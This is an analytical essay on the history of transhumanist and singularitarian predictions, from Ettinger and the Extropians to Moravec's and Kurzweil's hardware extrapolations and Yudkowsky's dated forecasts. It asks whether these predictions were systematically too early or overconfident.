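# Transhumanist and singularitarian predictions: are they systematically early or overconfident?

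## Who transhumanists and singularitarians are, and what they predict

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. Singularitarians expect a singularity, a period in which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange to foresee, and they work to bring it about safely or steer it. The two groups overlap a good deal, but many transhumanists care mostly about longer and healthier lives, and some doubt that a singularity will happen.

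People in both groups have been publishing forecasts since the 1960s. They have predicted that AI will be able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do (human-level AI), that ageing will end, that frozen bodies will be revived, and that human minds will be transferred to computers (uploading). They have also predicted molecular nanotechnology, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for machines that build objects by placing molecules with atomic precision. Many of these forecasts carried dates, and some of the dates have passed. Critics complain that the dates are too early or that the forecasters were too sure of them, and a forecaster can make either mistake without making the other.

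### From cryonics to the Extropians

The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, but a movement took longer to form. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) begins the movement's grassroots history with Robert Ettinger, whose 1962 book *The Prospect of Immortality* launched cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of later revival. Ettinger reasoned that medicine keeps improving and that chemical activity stops at low enough temperatures, so a body in liquid nitrogen can wait until doctors know how to repair both the freezing damage and whatever caused the death. His argument doesn't depend on when that happens, but it does require someone to keep replenishing the nitrogen. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw.

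FM-2030, born F. M. Esfandiary, expected change sooner. He taught futures studies at the New School in New York in the 1960s, gathered a group of optimistic futurists called the UpWingers, and took a new name that included the year he would turn 100. He predicted near-endless lifespans, settlements in space and the end of the nuclear family. Very little of this had happened when SCENARIO Magazine's *The Zombie Futurist* (2020) reviewed his books. He died of pancreatic cancer in 2000, aged 69. His body is preserved at Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona, with his revival tentatively planned for 2030.

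During the 1970s and 1980s, a handful of small Californian groups with overlapping memberships took up space settlement, nanotechnology and life extension. The historian Patrick McCray follows several of their members' careers in *California Dreamin'*, and Drexler's shows this overlap most clearly. As a student, Drexler worked for Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who designed space colonies, and helped to organise the L5 Society, which campaigned for them. In 1986 he published *Engines of Creation*, the book that made nanotechnology famous, and founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson to prepare for the technology. Cryonicists were among his first readers, because they had lacked an account of how revival might work and molecular machines gave them one. Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer at MIT, wrote the book's introduction, publicly supported cryonics and sat on Foresight's board.

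These interests were already linked when Max More, a philosophy student newly arrived in Los Angeles from Oxford, started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Morrow in 1988. The name was meant as the opposite of entropy. The two men then set up the Extropy Institute, whose few followers called themselves Extropians. In *Up, up and away*, a mocking but attentive newspaper portrait, McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paid members and another 500 people on the mailing list, though Goertzel, in *The Extropian Creed*, credits the magazine with several thousand subscribers before it moved to the Web in 1997.

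The Extropians' mailing list mattered more than their membership. Its regulars in the 1990s included the economist Robin Hanson, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the programmer Hal Finney. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager, also subscribed. In a letter urging an outsider to look into the group's ideas, Yudkowsky (1996, *Nanotechnology*) complained that to his fellow Extropians "the concept of actually DOING something is apparently foreign".

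In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted an organisation that was open to transhumanists of all political views and that academics might take seriously. The Extropians had combined technological optimism with libertarianism, and in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* Hughes contrasts them with the liberal democrats of the new association. The Extropy Institute closed in 2006, and the association later renamed itself Humanity+.

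### A singularity to welcome or to fear

The idea of a singularity has a separate origin. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, began calling this prospect the "singularity" in the 1980s. In a 1993 essay, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

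*Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* gives a simplified example of how a machine intelligence could speed up its own progress. The machine designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves into it, and completes the next doubling in half the time. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, so an endless series of doublings fits inside four years. The FAQ warns that the singularity is "not quite so simple", but the example shows why believers expect a sudden break and not merely faster progress.

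Beyond that, definitions differ. Vinge stressed unpredictability. Centauri Dreams quotes him as saying that life after the singularity is "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who extrapolates exponential trends in computing, defines the singularity as the point at which unenhanced human minds can no longer follow technical progress. In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicts it for 2045.

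The looseness irritated some Extropians. In September 1998 Hanson tried to define the idea more precisely by organising a mailing-list debate about Vinge's version alone, preserved as *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). Many people saw big, fast change coming, Hanson wrote, but "few seem to agree on what that is or why they think that". Vinge reduced his claim to two points: superhuman intelligence looked like a plausible result of continued progress, and what followed it would be harder to understand than past advances. He also ranked the possible futures. His first was a very abrupt singularity arising from many small networked processors. His second was no singularity at all, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

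Vinge, the man most closely identified with the singularity, ranked its failure to happen as more likely than most of the routes by which it might arrive. Hanson still complained, with reason, that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon all this would happen but would not elaborate on or defend them, and that Drexler had been just as reticent in public about the timing of nanotechnology.

Their deeper disagreement was over whether to look forward to the singularity. More wrote in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (1998) that profound innovation "excites rather than frightens us", and Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines. Vinge was more pessimistic, writing in 1993 that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence appeared. Yudkowsky held both positions in turn. In 2000 he wrote *The Singularitarian Principles* and co-founded the Singularity Institute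 for Artificial Intelligence, hoping to speed the arrival of a benevolent superintelligence. Within eight months he had begun to worry that great intelligence would not make an AI benevolent, and he turned to the problem of making AI "friendly".

Today's AI safety circles grew largely out of that change of mind. The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wrote extensively on Hanson's blog, *Overcoming Bias*, and then founded the forum *LessWrong*. The rationalist community formed around the forum, and its members try to reason better by studying probability and common errors of judgement. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Sandberg joined him, and wrote *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought the danger to a wide audience. Many people in these circles would not call themselves transhumanists, and some want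 to halt the technology the Extropians were impatient to see, but they inherited the expectation that it would come soon enough to matter.

### The outlook they shared

Max More listed "Practical Optimism" among the seven Extropian Principles and described it as "fueling action with positive expectations". He rejected blind faith as firmly as pessimism, because he thought people with blind faith wait for someone else to fix things. This reads as advice about how to act, and a person can follow it while expecting most projects to fail. But in the same passage he urged readers to dismiss "gloom, defeatism, and negativism", and a group that takes this advice seriously may find it awkward to publish the more pessimistic of two estimates.

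More's seventh principle, "Rational Thinking", by contrast, meant welcoming criticism of one's own beliefs. Some members went further and adopted pancritical rationalism, a theory that no belief, including the theory itself, is exempt from criticism. Hanson promoted "idea futures", markets in which people bet on disputed claims so that the price reflects how likely traders think the claims are. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, defended cryonics with a table of payoffs in which you live if you sign up and cryonics works, and are dead in every other case. The table omits two numbers a buyer would want, the cost of signing up and the probability that cryonics works. Even so, it is an argument from probability and includes no claim that revival is likely.

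These people differed from ordinary engineers mainly in starting from the question of whether a technology was possible. McCray observes that the enthusiasts he studied seldom asked whether it was commercially feasible or needed. Drexler called this approach "exploratory engineering", the design of things that nobody can yet build. McCray finds the same habit among the mainstream scientists who promoted supersonic airliners and missile defence, so it isn't a sign of eccentricity. A forecaster can learn almost nothing about timing from the fact that a technology is physically possible. In 2005 Bostrom thought that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but he still judged it very hard to determine in advance how difficult Drexler's machines would be to build and how long that would take.

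The Extropians gave dates anyway. Several of them wrote answers for newcomers, which Robert Munafo, a contributor, later edited and republished as *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* (Hibbert, Eder and colleagues). David Krieger, answering the question on nanotechnology, argued that it must be possible because living cells already run on molecular machines. He described desktop factories that could copy themselves and robots small enough to repair a cell from inside. If current trends continued, without world wars or economic upheaval, he thought such things could arrive "in as little as ten years", though his personal guess was 20 or 25. He also passed on Tim May's warning that the main obstacle was finding profitable uses for the intermediate steps, which would pay for the later ones.

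Krieger made his forecast in the 1990s. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* reprinted the passage word for word in about 2003, which restarted the ten years from a later date. This was more likely careless copying than a fresh judgement that nothing had changed, but a group that prized self-correction had still reprinted an old forecast without checking how much time had passed. Krieger's longer estimate, counted from any year of the 1990s, ran out by 2024, and nobody has built the desktop factory he predicted.

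Dani Eder, Peter McCluskey and Munafo reported that the most common guess for the date of the singularity was about 2035. To support it, they estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 synapses firing up to 1,000 times a second, for a total of 10<sup>17</sup> bits per second. In 1998, the cost of one engineer would buy personal computers with a combined capacity of about 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits per second, some 50,000 times less. Computing power per dollar was doubling about every two years, so sixteen doublings would close the gap in 32 years, or by about 2030. This calculation estimates when the hardware will become cheap, but not when anyone will know how to program it. Vinge thought the singularity might fail to happen for lack of that knowledge. The Extropy Institute said in its FAQ that not all transhumanists found the singularity a useful idea.

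### Wrong, early and overconfident

To distinguish the possible faults, suppose that in 2000 a forecaster gives a 90 percent chance that chemists will find a cure for baldness by 2015.

If no cure ever comes, the forecaster was wrong about whether it would happen. If chemists find one in 2024, the forecaster was right that it would happen but predicted it nine years too early. An observer in 2020 cannot tell these cases apart, because in both there is no cure yet.

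Whether the forecaster was overconfident depends on the 90 percent estimate. Someone who had given a 50 percent chance by 2015 and a 90 percent chance by 2040 would also have set the 50 percent date too early, but their range would have been wide enough to include what happened. A sceptic who was 90 percent sure in 2000 that no cure would come before 2050 would have been just as overconfident in the opposite direction. Being early is therefore about the direction of the errors, while overconfidence is about their size relative to the doubt the forecaster admitted to.

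One wrong prediction is weak evidence of overconfidence, since someone who says "90 percent" should be wrong one time in ten. A better test is calibration, which compares stated probabilities with how often the events occur across many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster makes 20 predictions at 90 percent and 20 at 60 percent. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 18 of the first group and 12 of the second should come true. If 13 and 12 come true instead, the forecaster is well calibrated at 60 percent but overconfident at 90 percent, where only 65 percent of the predictions came true. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get 13 or fewer right out of 20 only about once in 400 attempts.

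That last figure assumes that the predictions succeed or fail independently, but transhumanist predictions often do not. In Krieger's answers, uploading, repairing ageing cells and reviving frozen patients all depend on nanotechnology. If nanotechnology is late, all three will be late too, and counting them as three more misses would mostly be counting the same mistake again.

These forecasters also didn't quantify their confidence. Krieger attached no probability to his ten years or to his 20 or 25. Eder and his co-authors reported a "most common guess" with no range, and Vinge ranked his futures without saying how much likelier the first was than the second. Anyone can check whether dates like these were too early, but to show that the forecasters were overconfident, a critic has to decide how sure they meant to sound.

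## How the movements arrive at their dates

The Extropians who dated the singularity to about 2035 had estimated how much computing the brain does and worked out when that much would be cheap. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had been refining the same calculation since 1974. Kurzweil turned the falling cost of computing into a general law of technological progress. Drexler's argument, which was based on physics, gave no date, but his readers proposed several.

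### The price of a brain

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, because biologists understood it well and programmers had written software that did a similar job. A human retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second.

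Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer when it played, or one-thirtieth of his estimate for a whole brain. This matched the share of his brainpower that Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply to chess. But nobody had measured that share, and a tenth or a hundredth would have been just as plausible.

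Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, instead estimated the brain's computing power from its neural connections. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, and got 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure.

Both men then worked out when $1,000 would buy that much computing. Moravec chose this price because he thought machines with human abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. A $20 million supercomputer would be fast enough much sooner, but he couldn't see why anyone would use one just to imitate a single person.

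If the computing that $1,000 buys doubles at a steady rate, the wait is

years = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(target ÷ present level)

Suppose $1,000 bought 500 MIPS in 1999. (Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, credited a new $1,600 Apple laptop with somewhat more.) His target for the brain is 200,000 times higher. Reaching it takes 17.6 doublings, the base-2 logarithm of 200,000. At 18 months per doubling, that is 26 years, which gives 2025. If the brain does 100 times as much computing as he thought, reaching the target takes another 6.6 doublings, and the date moves ten years to 2035.

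| Brain estimate (instructions per second) | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 2010 | 2015 | 2021 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> | 2017 | 2025 | 2034 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 2023 | 2035 | 2048 |

With an 18-month doubling time, a hundredfold error in the brain estimate shifts the predicted date by only a decade. Kurzweil wrote that even errors of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years. An error in the doubling time has a larger effect. Raising it from 12 months to 24 delays the date in the middle row by almost 18 years, as much as a 3,000-fold error in the brain estimate would at 18 months.

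Kurzweil set a much higher target than Moravec but still expected to reach it by about 2023, because he assumed that the doubling time, already down to about a year, would keep shrinking. He also assumed that hardware designed for brain-like calculations would do them at least 100 times more cheaply than ordinary processors.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his forecasts had changed. In 1974 he put the brain at 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second and thought that a project on the scale of Apollo could build a computer that fast in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the late 1990s his estimate had risen to 10<sup>14</sup>, and he expected a $1,000 machine to reach it by about 2030, some 45 years later than his original date.

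Moravec's 1974 chart showed the cost of transistors falling a hundredfold every decade, so the hundredfold rise in his brain estimate accounts for only about ten of those years. Most of the rest comes from the budget, since at that rate a price of a few billion dollars takes a little over thirty years to fall to $1,000. He was roughly right about how fast computers would improve, but much too hopeful about how much anyone would soon spend on AI.

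### What a price curve leaves out

Like the Extropians' calculation, the formula leaves out software. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. If McCarthy was right, the price of computing is of little use in predicting the date.

Moravec replied that AI programs improve about as fast as researchers get better machines. A program running at 1 MIPS could follow a white line, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers were short of money and bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, so their programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech and drive cars long distances. This is good evidence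 that slow hardware had held the field back, but it doesn't show that hardware was the only obstacle, because researchers were also moving from rules written by hand to programs that learned from examples in the same years.

Both forecasters allowed some time for software. Kurzweil called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and *Rise of the Robots* has machines starting to rival human intelligence by 2050, at least twenty years after Moravec's hardware date. Kurzweil's gap is much shorter. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he expects that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a person can, six years after his date for a $1,000 brain. The formula provides no basis for choosing between six years and twenty. The Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* raises the possibility that a long gap could also make the eventual change more abrupt, because if someone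 finds the missing idea when hardware is already plentiful, many machines can use it at once.

Learning programs need examples as well as processors. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by volunteers. Such programs also need more computing power to learn than to run. Moravec expected factories to train robot software on machines perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own computer and then copy the result. A developer who couldn't afford the larger machine would have to wait another 15 years for it to become cheap, if computing power doubled every 18 months.

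Higher spending can also bring the date forward. AI companies have spent far more than $20 million on training a single model. Moravec thought nobody would have reason to spend that much, so in this respect his forecast was too late.

A working technology also takes time to spread. In Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), the neurologist Steven Novella gave the example of speech recognition, which had improved in accuracy more and more slowly and had been adopted by far fewer people than Kurzweil predicted. Novella suggested that in some fields each one percent improvement might be ten times harder than the one before. If that means ten times as much computing, and computing power doubles every 18 months, each improvement takes five years. Users would then see slow, steady progress even though computers were improving exponentially.

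### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil began studying trends to time his inventions better. He explained in Edge's *The Singularity* that most inventions fail because they reach the market at the wrong time. His 2001 essay extended this study of trends to the whole history of life and technology.

Kurzweil argues in his law of accelerating returns that progress speeds up because people use each generation of tools to make the next. In his account, any single method follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then levelling off as it nears its limits, but a new method takes over before the overall trend stalls. His best example is computing. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 machines and found one trend running through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between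 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

He explained the steepening with a small model. Let *V* be the computing power a dollar buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. *V* is proportional to *W*, and people add to *W* at a rate proportional to the computing they have. With constant spending, d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, which gives ordinary exponential growth. If spending also grows exponentially, at a rate *g*, the equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *k*e<sup>*gt*</sup>*W*, and the growth rate itself rises exponentially. Critics dispute the model's assumptions that growth has no ceiling and that discoveries don't get harder once people have made the easy ones.

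The steepening matters more the further ahead a forecast reaches. Using a formula fitted to his data, Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2023 and of ten billion brains in about 2049. If growth had continued at the formula's rate for 2000, those dates would be about 2028 and 2068. His 2045 date for the singularity falls in the later period, where the steepening has the most effect. That date also depends on a threshold he chose, a billionfold increase in human intelligence through merging with machines. He acknowledged that the curve itself has no break.

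### Modis and the milestones

Kurzweil applied his law of accelerating returns to all of history, using graphs of milestones from the early universe to the internet. The gaps between milestones shrink from billions of years to decades. One of his main graphs used data from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, who was unhappy with this use of his data.

Modis (2006) explained in *The Singularity Myth* that some of the 14 lists of milestones he had collected were poor. One came without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. He made both with the other 12 lists in front of him. Kurzweil checked none of this, added Modis's average of 13 of the lists as a 15th, and claimed 15 independent sources.

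The main difficulty is that people recall recent events in more detail than distant ones, and better sources would not remove it. Suppose someone picks one turning point from about ten years ago, one from a hundred years ago, one from a thousand, and so on. The gaps between them will shrink towards the present whenever that person lives, so a Roman who did the same would have found history speeding up towards Roman times.

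A more careful analysis is open to the same doubt. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, found that Modis's milestones fit a simple formula almost perfectly, with the number per year equal to about 2 ÷ (2029 − year). Unlike an exponential, this formula reaches infinity at a finite date, 2029. A list that the physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently gave 2027. The agreement is less striking than it looks, because Modis and Panov were looking back from about the same year. Korotayev himself expects progress to slow after those dates. Close fits have misled people before. As Alexander (2019) recounts in *1960*, the physicist Heinz von Foerster fitted equations to population history that put the end of the world on 13 November 2026.

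Modis's other objection was that no growth stays exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, gives the usual formula for an S-curve,

*X*(*t*) = *M* ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*t* − *t*₀)</sup>)

where *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the midpoint and *α* the steepness. Early on, this is almost identical to an exponential. By the time growth reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is still only 15 percent too high, so a forecaster with early data can't tell where the ceiling is.

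Modis went on to argue, much less convincingly, that computing and similar trends had only about a tenfold increase left. He assumed that a trend reaches the "knee" of its curve, Kurzweil's term for the point where it begins to have serious effects on society, at roughly a tenth of its ceiling. Yet he had pointed out that an exponential has no knee and that people place it by eye. If a trend still looks exponential, its ceiling may be ten or a billion times its current level.

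In a reply published with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil wrote that he had never denied that each method levels off. He said his law concerned measures such as calculations per second per dollar, which had kept growing through every change of method. Modis had already argued that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve with its own ceiling. Kurzweil accepted that physics sets a limit but put it trillions of times above present levels. On this point they disagree only about the height of the ceiling, and data from the rising part of the curve cannot show who is right.

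Kurzweil also dismissed Modis's figures on economic output and nuclear power, because these are not information technologies. But in 2001 he had written that the law "applies to all of technology". The narrower version is easier to defend, but it gives less support to forecasts about anything but computing. A sympathetic reviewer on *LessWrong* also accused him of cherry-picking, and said that plenty of technologies had broken his law (*review of kurzweil the singularity is near*).

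Modis made his own forecasts, with mixed results. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, a 2020 update, he noted that an exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none. His S-curve put the next one at about 2033. By 2025, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, he was counting AI as a milestone comparable to the internet, and he expected the next in about 2050. The AI milestone came well before 2033, and counting it as one was his own judgment.

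### Allen and the missing software

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published the best-known criticism of the 2045 date. They argued that Kurzweil's laws merely describe past progress and "will work until they don't". They also argued that faster computers would not be enough, because programmers would first need a scientific understanding of human thought, and each advance in that understanding tends to reveal further complexity, which they called the "complexity brake". The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints much of the exchange.

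Kurzweil compared technology to a gas. Physicists can't predict the path of one molecule, but they can predict the behaviour of the whole gas very accurately. The comparison makes his law seem more reliable than it is, because a gas contains an enormous number of molecules under steady conditions, whereas a few large companies can change the course of the computer industry.

Kurzweil had a more specific answer on software. He argued that the genome contains the brain's design and compresses to only tens of millions of bytes, so the brain's 100 trillion connections must consist mostly of repeated patterns. The biologist PZ Myers had attacked this reasoning a year earlier, in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010). He argued that a developing brain gains information at every stage of its growth, so the size of the genome doesn't limit the brain's complexity.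 Similarly, counting the transistors in a processor doesn't reveal how much information it took to write Microsoft Word. Even if Kurzweil was right that the design is compact, its size wouldn't predict how long scientists will take to understand it.

He had better evidence in his later reply to Modis, which cites a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Software can therefore advance faster than hardware, at least on a problem that mathematicians have already defined precisely, but nobody had such a definition of general intelligence.

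AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* concluded that Allen had not measured progress in brain science or AI well enough to rule out 2045. Allen also thought researchers were unlikely to create the equivalent of a brain from scratch by then. The AI systems of the 2020s largely took that approach, training on huge collections of text with little detailed knowledge of the brain. Kurzweil was also wrong about how AI would develop, because he had expected brain research to lead the way.

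### From a possible machine to a date

Drexler based his argument for molecular nanotechnology on physics rather than on a trend. In *Engines of Creation*, and more technically in *Nanosystems* (1992), he explained how exploratory engineering could show that a machine was feasible. The designer uses only well-established physics and assumes an unfavourable value for every uncertain quantity. If the design still works with room to spare, a machine of that kind is possible, though engineers may eventually build a better one.

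One objection was that heat would shake a microscopic arm too much for it to place atoms accurately. The typical displacement of a springy arm is √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ÷ *s*), where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *s* the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a tenth of the width of an atom. A designer can answer the objection by calculation, by showing that an arm could be that stiff. Chemistry is needed to determine whether the atom would then bond where the arm puts it.

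Arguments that a molecular assembler is possible describe the finished machine, but its date depends on the steps needed to build it. The first assembler would need very precise parts, and the obvious tool for making them is another assembler. Engineers would have to work up to it through cruder machines, and nobody knew how many stages that would take. In rocketry, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the theory of flight into space in 1903, but the first satellite didn't fly until 1957, and his equations would have been correct whatever the date.

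People who wanted a date for nanotechnology had to find one elsewhere. In the Extropian FAQ, Krieger assumed that current trends would continue. When a Nobel laureate said on a panel that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they would take a century at the current rate of progress. But he said the rate was doubling every decade, so they would take only 25 years.

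If the rate of progress doubles smoothly every ten years, the answer is about 30 years. Kurzweil's figure of 25 is exact if progress runs throughout each decade at the rate it should reach only at the decade's end. He also believed that the doubling was speeding up, which would shorten the wait. The larger weakness is the hundred-year estimate, because the laureate offered no calculation for it and may already have allowed for faster progress.

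Kurzweil could also cite miniaturisation. He estimated that technology was shrinking 5.6-fold in each dimension every decade. At that rate, chip features, then about 100 nanometres across, would reach one nanometre after about 27 years. But chipmakers shrink features by projecting and etching finer patterns, which doesn't give them a machine that builds objects atom by atom.

These routes lead to similar dates. *Kurzweil Can See the Future* (2014) quotes Kurzweil as expecting full molecular nanotechnology "around 2025", a few years before human-level AI. His 2001 essay had linked the two, predicting that by about 2030 robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record its connections in enough detail for programmers to copy the design. AI developed this way depended on the robots, so a delay in nanotechnology would have delayed it too.

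## The case that their dates are too early and too confident

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge acknowledged the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for thirty years. A prediction of "within thirty years" can be repeated indefinitely, so Vinge also gave fixed dates. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

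Critics have since extended Platt's observation to today's predictions. Since the 1960s, people have expected machine superintelligence within a few decades, and their dates keep passing without it, so we should expect today's dates to be too early as well. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), the economist John Quiggin compares superhuman AI to fusion power, saying both are always 20 years away.

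The movement's own writings contain many examples. In 2001, Dan Clemmensen, a regular on the Extropians' mailing list, wrote there that he still expected the singularity in 2006. The web page *Futurist Thought and Singularity* gives a "gut-feeling estimate" made in about 1998 and includes a later remark that people tend to push their dates back over time. Yudkowsky gave one date in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) and a more precise forecast in a mailing-list message, *Re: Posthuman Politics* (2001).

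| Forecaster | Made in | Date given | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1965 | By 2000 | "more probable than not" |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005–2030 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" |
| Author of *Futurist Thought and Singularity* | About 1998 | 2010–2014 | "somewhere between late 2010 and late 2014" |
| Yudkowsky | 1999–2000 | 2020 | "AI at 2020 CRNS" (current rate, no singularity) |
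| Clemmensen | 2001 | 2006 | "I'm still on track for 2006" |
| Yudkowsky | 2001 | 2005–2020 | "2005-2020 covers nine-tenths of the probability spectrum" |

Five of these six dates passed without the event, but the mistakes are not equally bad. Good claimed only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not, which left a substantial chance that he was wrong. Vinge's range has four years left, and *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) describes people in San Francisco arguing about whether such an explosion is near.

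These differences are sometimes lost in collections of failed predictions. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists Vinge's forecast as falsified in 2023, although he named 2030 right after writing "thirty years". It also reduces Yudkowsky's range of 2005 to 2020 to 2010 alone. Until human-level AI exists, every predicted date that passes will be a miss, so a list of expired forecasts cannot include one that was too late.

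### What Yudkowsky expected

Yudkowsky's early forecasts deserve more attention than the others because he attached probabilities to them. He was also trying to build the machine himself.

The dates 2005 and 2010 in *The Plan to Singularity* were targets, though critics sometimes quote them as Yudkowsky's forecast. He wrote that 2010 was "not the most likely date". He thought nanotechnology would probably lead to a war that could destroy humanity, so he wanted a superintelligent AI to exist first. If nobody intervened and progress continued at the rate of the time, he expected nanotechnology in about 2010 and AI in about 2020, so the AI project had to bring AI forward by ten years.

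Within about a year, the target had become a forecast. In *What's in store for 2008?*, list member Fehlinger (2001) noted that Yudkowsky had moved the singularity from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. Fehlinger welcomed the change because he would have been 83 in 2035. Yudkowsky replied the same day that he had moved the date mainly because he had "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a cluster of ordinary computers. He had previously imagined the whole human race pooling its computing power for the job.

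He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. He thought that because neurons fire only about 200 times a second, the brain used most of its enormous parallel capacity to make up for its slowness. At an 18-month doubling time, that cut brings a hardware date forward by 15 to 20 years, about as far as he had moved from 2025 to 2008. He added that nanotechnology and cognitive science had advanced faster than he expected. Finally, he had begun asking how soon he would need to act to be in time for the singularity. That question is sensible for planning, but it favours early dates because being caught unprepared is worse than being ready too soon.

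Samantha Atkins, another member of the list, wasn't impressed and asked where he had written up the design and where the development, funding and staffing plans were (Atkins, 2001). His first reason depended entirely on an untested idea.

In October 2001, Yudkowsky described his estimate as a probability curve that peaked between 2008 and 2010 and fell below 5 percent at 2005 and 2020. The next day he put 90 percent of the probability between 2005 and 2020, or between 2005 and 2025 if nobody organised an effort to bring the singularity about. He called a singularity in 2050 "beyond the fringes of probability" unless there was a nuclear war or a crusade against technology, and said it was not worth planning for. His dates were early even for an Extropian, since most "mainstream" projections on the list lay between 2020 and 2050, according to Clemmensen.

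These numbers let a reader test Yudkowsky for overconfidence as well as earliness. He gave at most a 10 percent chance that 2020 would pass without a singularity, and it did. Someone who gave even odds of a singularity by 2020 would also have been early, but would have given the actual outcome at least five times as much probability. The 2025 extension has also run out. To his credit, Yudkowsky knew he was taking a risk. He was answering the suggestion that people choose 2040 or 2050 so they won't be around to look foolish, and he wrote that he was exposing himself to "the test of fire".

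His nanotechnology forecast followed a similar pattern. In an essay last updated in 1999, he guessed that the technology would arrive "no later than 2010" and would probably be used to destroy the planet. He mentioned a graph of the smallest things people could manipulate, which reached the size of an atom in about 2035. He set the graph aside and chose a date about 25 years earlier because researchers had since moved single atoms and formed bonds between them in a few laboratory experiments.

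The probabilities he published in *The Plan to Singularity* were less extreme than that sentence. Starting from the guesses of Drexler and other experts, he gave nanotechnology a 65 percent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015 and a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, with 2012 as the middle date. He then moved the middle date to 2010 or earlier, which still left a substantial chance that nanotechnology would arrive after 2010. But the 95 percent range ended in 2020, and nobody had built Drexler's machines by then.

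### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies

These forecasts became controversial again in 2022, after Yudkowsky began writing that misaligned AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried that newcomers to the field were adopting this estimate because they admired Yudkowsky. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argues that Yudkowsky's record gave them no reason to trust his estimate more than that of any other intelligent person who had studied the subject for a long time.

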